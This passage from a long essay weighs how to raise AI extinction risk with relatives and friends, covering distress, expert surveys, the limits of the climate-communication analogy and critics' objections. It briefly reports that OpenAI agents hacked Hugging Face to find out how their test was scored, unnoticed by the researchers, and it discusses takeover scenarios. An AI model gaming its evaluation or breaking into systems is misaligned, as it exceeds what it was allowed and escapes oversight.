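| Friends who are already worried, with help to make the call | 26 | 5 | 0.2 |
| People prone to anxiety, with no special help | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The first and last rows use the main values from the earlier estimate. The middle row shows a case where every friend is strongly worried and the speaker's help raises the chance of a call by 20 percentage points, the highest value considered before. Including the extra calls by housemates gives 100 × 0.20 × 1.3 = 26.

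People will disagree about whether one call to a legislator is worth a relative's bad week, but on these figures, approaching adults at random causes 25 times as much distress per call as helping a worried friend to call. The ratio depends mostly on the number of calls, so it would hold even if the true rate of distress were much lower in both groups. Choosing whom to talk to probably matters more than improving the wording.

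### Children and anxious relatives

For some people, reading a few articles about AI is enough to cause suffering. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images without consent. She feels that if she keeps thinking about a danger, she will be safe from it. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control. A friend who kept sending her news about AI could easily undo that progress.

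Young children can't call a legislator or weigh one expert against another, so when they are warned of a terrible threat, they can do nothing about it. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes elementary school teachers who told lurid stories about radiation and said Soviet missiles were accurate enough to hit the principal's car. The writer, then a pupil, thought it would be a miracle to reach ten. A lifetime of such warnings has left the writer skeptical of new ones, including those about AI, though that is starting to change. Frightening children may make them harder to warn as adults, although one person's memories can't establish that.

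This is also a reason not to copy the North Carolina climate course too closely. The children in that experiment became more concerned themselves, which seems acceptable for a course about local weather and wildlife. A course on extinction would have to frighten ten-year-olds to reach their parents, and campaigners could approach the parents directly instead.

Older children may bring up the subject themselves, as the software executive's teenagers did over dinner in Texas. If their parents refuse to answer, the children are left with whatever they saw on their phones. A parent can honestly say that some experts think an AI catastrophe could happen, others think it's very unlikely, and many people are working to prevent it.

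### Frightening people who can do little

Suppose a man wants to warn his grandmother about AI risk. She sleeps badly and would never contact a politician, so the warning would worry her without making anyone safer. He might feel better for having told her, but that is a weak justification for frightening her.

The grandmother's fear could also exceed the danger. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz) quotes James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni said in the same article that he worries far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. If he is right, she would have lost sleep over something she had little reason to fear.

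But keeping quiet is also a burden, as the man who wrote to his family after Passover found. Relatives may also want to know. When Coxon resigned, a Tom's Guide writer got a text from their mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing. Someone deciding whether to have a child or change careers might feel betrayed to learn later that a brother who worked on AI had hidden his fears. Many adults have already heard the worst fears about AI. Vesti.bg cites polls in which 64% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become powerful enough to seriously threaten human survival. It is condescending to decide for them that they can't cope with a conversation about it.

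Adults who do want to know may still find it painful. In *Happy Thanksgiving*, Twyman (2026) writes as a father who looks forward to silly debates over a grandchild's name. He was left "haunted" by essays from young AI researchers, including one who urged his own friends and family to think seriously about how fast their lives could change. These researchers were strangers, and the same words from Twyman's son or daughter would probably have hurt more. Much of his sadness was for the researchers, who he thought should be enjoying their youth. Twyman took the warning seriously, but his sympathy was close to the kind that annoyed the Swede.

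A frightening estimate may also lead a relative to make bad decisions. Even someone who accepts Jurkovic's 20% has an 80% chance of celebrating the holidays in 2027, and would then still need a degree or savings. Anyone who passes on such an estimate should mention this.

The speaker can avoid much of the harm by asking first: "I've been worrying about something to do with AI. Do you want to hear about it?" Asking still reveals that there is a worry, but it lets the other person say no or ask for the short version. A grandmother, for example, can then decide for herself, which respects her more than frightening her without warning or assuming she shouldn't be told.

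Some people worried about AI feel they are wasting time whenever they talk about anything else. In WBOI's *AI has sparked anxiety* (2026), the Christian writer Michael Sacasas recalls an essay that C. S. Lewis wrote three years after the first atomic bombs. Lewis thought that if a bomb was going to destroy everyone, they should be working, bathing the children or chatting with friends over a pint when it came. This would be a poor excuse for not calling a legislator, but a call takes only a few minutes and leaves the rest of the holiday for talking about other things.

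## How far the climate findings carry over to AI

Much of the evidence on private conversation comes from research on climate change, and some of it depends on conditions that don't hold for AI. Someone who talks to a friend about the climate can tell them what nearly all climate scientists believe about warming that has already been measured. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, and experts disagree about whether it will. The two risks also differ in how fast they are growing and who can stop them, which affects what a conversation can achieve even if it convinces the listener.

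### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

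One question asked for the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter said 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

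*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% without experts having become twice as worried.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group randomly assigns different wordings to check whether they affect the answers, and that all three wordings gave a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This addresses the wording, but people who share Dietterich's view may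 still decline to take the survey. If only 20% of those who ignored the latest invitation would have said 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, rather than the 51% found among respondents.

AI researchers may also take the risk seriously without thinking about it much. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their concerns. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

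### What a truthful speaker can say

The feedback loop in the Yale study depends on people learning that scientists agree. An accurate conversation about the climate could raise a typical American's estimate of that agreement by 47 points, from 50% to 97%. If people also guess that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, a conversation could raise their estimate by only one point, because the survey figure is 51%. Nobody seems to have asked the public for this guess. If most people would say 20% of researchers, a conversation could still correct them, but a bare majority is a much weaker reason to believe something than near-unanimous agreement.

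The individual estimates people heard in 2026 are even further apart. In the table, the forecasters' figure comes from The Irish Times, Geoffrey Hinton's from International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and Neel Nanda's from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The last two figures in the table come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

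| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with good records, and other experts | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI killing everyone within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
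| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, partly because the estimates assume different conditions. Williams's estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing, which is what campaigners hope to change. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

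Instead of quoting one of these people, Priya could tell her father that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, while a quarter saw 1% or less. Giving the uncertainty in numbers needn't make him trust her less. A research summary on the AI Impacts blog says stating uncertainty this way makes people less confident in the number, as it should, but is otherwise fine.

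She could add that 72% of the researchers wanted more work on AI safety, the closest the survey came to a consensus. She couldn't say that researchers want a slowdown, because 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 almost 40% of 103 researchers told the news site Cybernews that the most advanced systems should develop more slowly. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten points, so this doesn't show that opinion has changed.

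Researchers agree more about smaller disasters, but these figures are easy to misuse. In a 2026 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years if nothing changed. Their examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which a severe hurricane can cause.

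Her father might check her figures with a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers, about 10%, were close to the researchers' median. The models probably learned such figures from text about surveys like this one, so a chatbot's 10% shouldn't count as a second opinion.

#### The facts both sides accept

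A conversation about AI can also start from facts that optimists and pessimists share. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In the arguments about extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop defenses as AI improves, including personal assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks keeping control of AI forever would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a century or more, and that nobody would get a second chance after a fatal mistake.

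Priya can explain this disagreement without settling it. Her father can't check a probability of 10%, but he has some experience of whether people usually fix a technology's faults in time, and he can consider whether AI would be different. She should spell out why she thinks one thing would lead to another, because the podcast guests left about a third of such claims unstated. The guests were also confident public speakers, so disagreements within a family may be less clear.

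### Evidence, parties and speed

Climate campaigners can point to rising temperatures and seas. The best comparable evidence for AI is how existing systems behave. SMARTmania reports that the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their test was scored. A worried person can talk about that incident, but it only hints that worse could follow, whereas rising temperatures are already part of the harm that climate scientists predict. Conversation is therefore less likely to convince people about AI catastrophe than about climate change, even when both speakers are well informed.

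Conversations about AI still have an advantage over those about climate, because fewer people have a party position to defend. Jeffrey Heninger argues on the AI Impacts blog that growing partisanship didn't make environmentalism more popular or effective, and that other movements should avoid it. AI's advantage may not last. Republican leaders oppose a slowdown and several prominent Democrats have called for new limits, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, published after the Democrats won the November midterms. Majorities in both parties still supported stricter regulation. Conversations across party lines are probably more useful now than they will be later.

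Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has said that climate change left decades to respond and AI may not, according to International Business Times Australia. Researchers disagree about how much time there is. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap between the two dates was even wider in 2023, at more than 69 years.

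The sooner AI becomes dangerous, the less useful slow persuasion is and the more important it is to ask for something now. If the danger is decades away, a friend who becomes slightly more concerned this year may vote differently for the rest of her life, but if it is three years away, she may get only one chance to vote for president. The timeline depends largely on whether AI will speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on this.

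### What people can do and who decides

Someone who starts to worry about the climate can insulate their house or fly less. These actions barely affect the climate, but they reduce emissions, and a friend can see them. There is no good equivalent for AI. Giving up a chatbot deprives an AI company of one customer and does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

This makes conversation about AI less satisfying, since it is harder to suggest a remedy the listener believes in. It may also save some effort, because skeptics in McGrath's climate program changed their minds more about what governments should do than about how they themselves should live. A friend worried about AI can go straight to government policy. But unless the speaker asks for some political action, the listener may have nothing to do.

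Billions of people and firms add to climate change, while a few companies and governments control the most advanced AI. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged the public and AI users to be the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Geoffrey Irving partly disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation and could simply stop.

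Few people make the decisions about AI, so a conversation with one of them could matter a great deal, but most people don't know any. Conversations with anyone else are less useful for AI than for the climate unless they lead to pressure on someone who can act. Friends who work at an AI company or on a legislator's staff are exceptions.

### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should mostly talk about topics other than extinction. By November 2025, prominent people had been warning about extinction for about three years without producing a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, even after well-known researchers signed open letters. In August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing after news reports linked suicides to chatbots.

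Besides people's avoidance of reminders of death, the researchers blame two habits of mind. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves faster and faster seems unrealistic. They also find it hard to care about things unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers compare AI with nuclear war, which the 1983 film *The Day After* made vivid to the public. Viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, but nobody has memories of an AI takeover.

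Trippenbach and colleagues would start with concerns about jobs and children instead, to make AI a political priority. Campaigners could then press for legal measures that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. The researchers compare this with environmentalism, which brought together separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy. They admit that politicians might stop at something minor, such as age limits for chatbots.

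The lack of a mass movement is weak evidence for this plan. Job losses were in the news during the same three years and don't seem to have produced one either. The researchers acknowledge that search data are a limited guide to public interest, and that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on AI. The research on fear gives some reason to doubt their explanation about death, since frightening messages didn't generally backfire.

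Their message test is stronger evidence. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times, and the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test included only three messages about extinction. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. Better wording might have raised the average for extinction too, although the researchers found that the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

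A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the messages are. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction persuades 10. Extinction would rank last, just as it would if it persuaded nobody. A movement doesn't need everyone, either. The researchers note that warnings of mortal danger moved the people who already work on AI safety, and a campaign may gain more from a few such people than from many who sign a petition and forget about it.

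In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore rank highest and still lead people to look for a training course instead of calling a legislator.

In private, a speaker can choose the subject that suits the listener. If a cousin is worried about losing her job, it makes sense to start with work. But if the speaker's real fear is extinction, they should say so before asking her to do anything, because she may reasonably feel misled if she finds out later.

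#### What autumn 2026 changed

Millions of people engaged with the extinction warning when Coxon resigned, a response that Trippenbach and colleagues had thought unlikely. They had suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. The surge in readers of Wikipedia's article suggests that the warning, like the suicide stories a year earlier, sent people looking for information, at least briefly.

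But the warning came after a summer of concrete events. According to a Bloomberg analysis, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, people who predict an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. That changed after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. This fits the researchers' view that people respond to things they can picture. Nobody can tell how much attention Coxon would have received without the hack.

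The researchers also claimed that such warnings don't produce *sustained* mobilization, and a single autumn is too short to refute that. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The essay describes someone reading the warnings of September 2026 and then asking a chatbot to draft an email. People who use chatbots may still be concerned about AI, just as people who drive to work may still care about the climate. But the poll shows that a majority can hold this belief for a year without most of them doing anything noticeable about it.

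The midterms don't settle the matter either. NDTV reports that shares in AI companies fell sharply after the Democrats won because investors expected more scrutiny of data centers, but that doesn't show why people voted as they did. A better test would be whether voters name AI among their main concerns in the spring of 2027, and whether the people who joined groups in September are still going to meetings.

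On balance, what happened in autumn 2026 shows that the public can take in a warning about extinction. The researchers' practical advice holds in a weaker form. A frightening claim spreads further when people can connect it to something that has happened, and what they do next still depends on whether someone gives them a task.

### The case against spreading the fear

Some critics think this concern shouldn't spread at all. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She notes that one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while the forecasters in the table above thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely. She suspects the lower figures are closer to the truth, but mainly concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

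Véliz also thinks that panic over these forecasts makes the world more dangerous, because frightened people may fail to act or may hand power to anyone who promises to keep them safe. If she is right, a person who repeats such a forecast to friends or family adds slightly to the danger they want to reduce.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, argues that extinction by a rogue AI is possible but extremely unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. To do without us, it would need fully automated mines, factories and power plants. Building those would take a long time, and people could intervene at every stage.

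They also argue that attention is limited. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, so working on extinction leaves less time for surveillance, biased decisions and workers' rights. Some remedies may also conflict. Restricting the release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. The essay compares fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation should outweigh everything else.

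The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if the probability is tiny. In a world of eight billion people, even the 0.38% chance that Véliz finds more believable means about 30 million expected deaths, which justifies some attention without assuming an infinite loss. Richards and colleagues could argue that the real probability is lower still, though it is hard to be confident of that if, as Véliz says, nobody can predict these things. Engineers who don't know whether a bridge is safe have a reason to inspect it, and uncertainty about AI is likewise a poor reason to stop talking about its dangers.

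The argument that people could intervene in time holds only if they notice the danger. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI's researchers didn't know during the test that their agents were breaking into Hugging Face. That incident was far less serious than extinction, but it shows that people can miss a warning sign in a system they are supposed to be watching. Even if they notice the danger, someone must be willing to stop a profitable project, and public concern makes that more likely.

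In the online experiments mentioned at the start, warnings about extinction didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. This answers the objection about distraction for friends and relatives, but not for legislatures, where one bill can displace another. Richards and colleagues themselves concede that talk of extinction may draw attention to AI safety.

Véliz's point about panic deserves more weight because it is consistent with the research on fear and the accounts of people who couldn't sleep. But it counts against frightening people and leaving them helpless, not against telling them that experts disagree and asking them to write to a representative. Véliz calls democracy the chief among humanity's great inventions, and a voter who demands public oversight of AI is using it. Her criticism applies most strongly to someone who repeats "a 10% chance that we all die" as though it were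 a measurement.

### Which findings should transfer

The last column of the table is a judgment. Findings that depend on a relationship between two people should carry over fairly well, because the relationship stays the same when the subject changes. Findings that depend on an expert consensus, or on an action as easy and familiar as voting, should carry over less well.

| Mechanism | Evidence outside AI | Evidence within AI | Expected transfer |
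|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and perceived consensus reinforce each other | Two small correlations over seven months, possibly due to lasting differences between people | None on talk, and researchers are divided about extinction | Weak |
| People learn that others worry too | Large misjudgments about the climate, with mixed results from correcting them | In a 2023 poll, guesses about belief in extinction were roughly right or too high | Weak |
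| One person speaks and others follow | A small average effect, perhaps larger among family and friends | Testimony about ridicule and embarrassment | Moderate |
| A relative gets someone to listen | Children raised their parents' concern in an experiment with uneven dropout | No test with relatives; a Harvard audience became more worried after an expert's talk | Moderate for attention, weak for belief |
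| Personal stories change minds | Small, lasting effects on prejudice in randomized experiments | Readers of short explainers said they were more concerned, but there was no control group | Weak for a forecast of extinction |
| Talk leads to political action | Voting spreads within households; climate conversations raised intentions but not action | Stories of individual legislators and volunteers | Moderate if the listener already worries, otherwise weak |
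| Friends recruit friends | Turnout rose by about 8 to 13 points in studies of voting | Groups' own records, without a comparison | Moderate for one simple task, weak for lasting membership |
| Sharing a warning online | A tiny effect per person on voting, mostly through close friends | Huge reach for one resignation post, with little known about ordinary sharers | Weak for a public post, moderate for a message to a close friend |
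| Talk causes distress | Repeatedly discussing troubles predicted anxiety and depression in girls | Reports from therapists and parents | Moderate, and probably strongest for anxious people |
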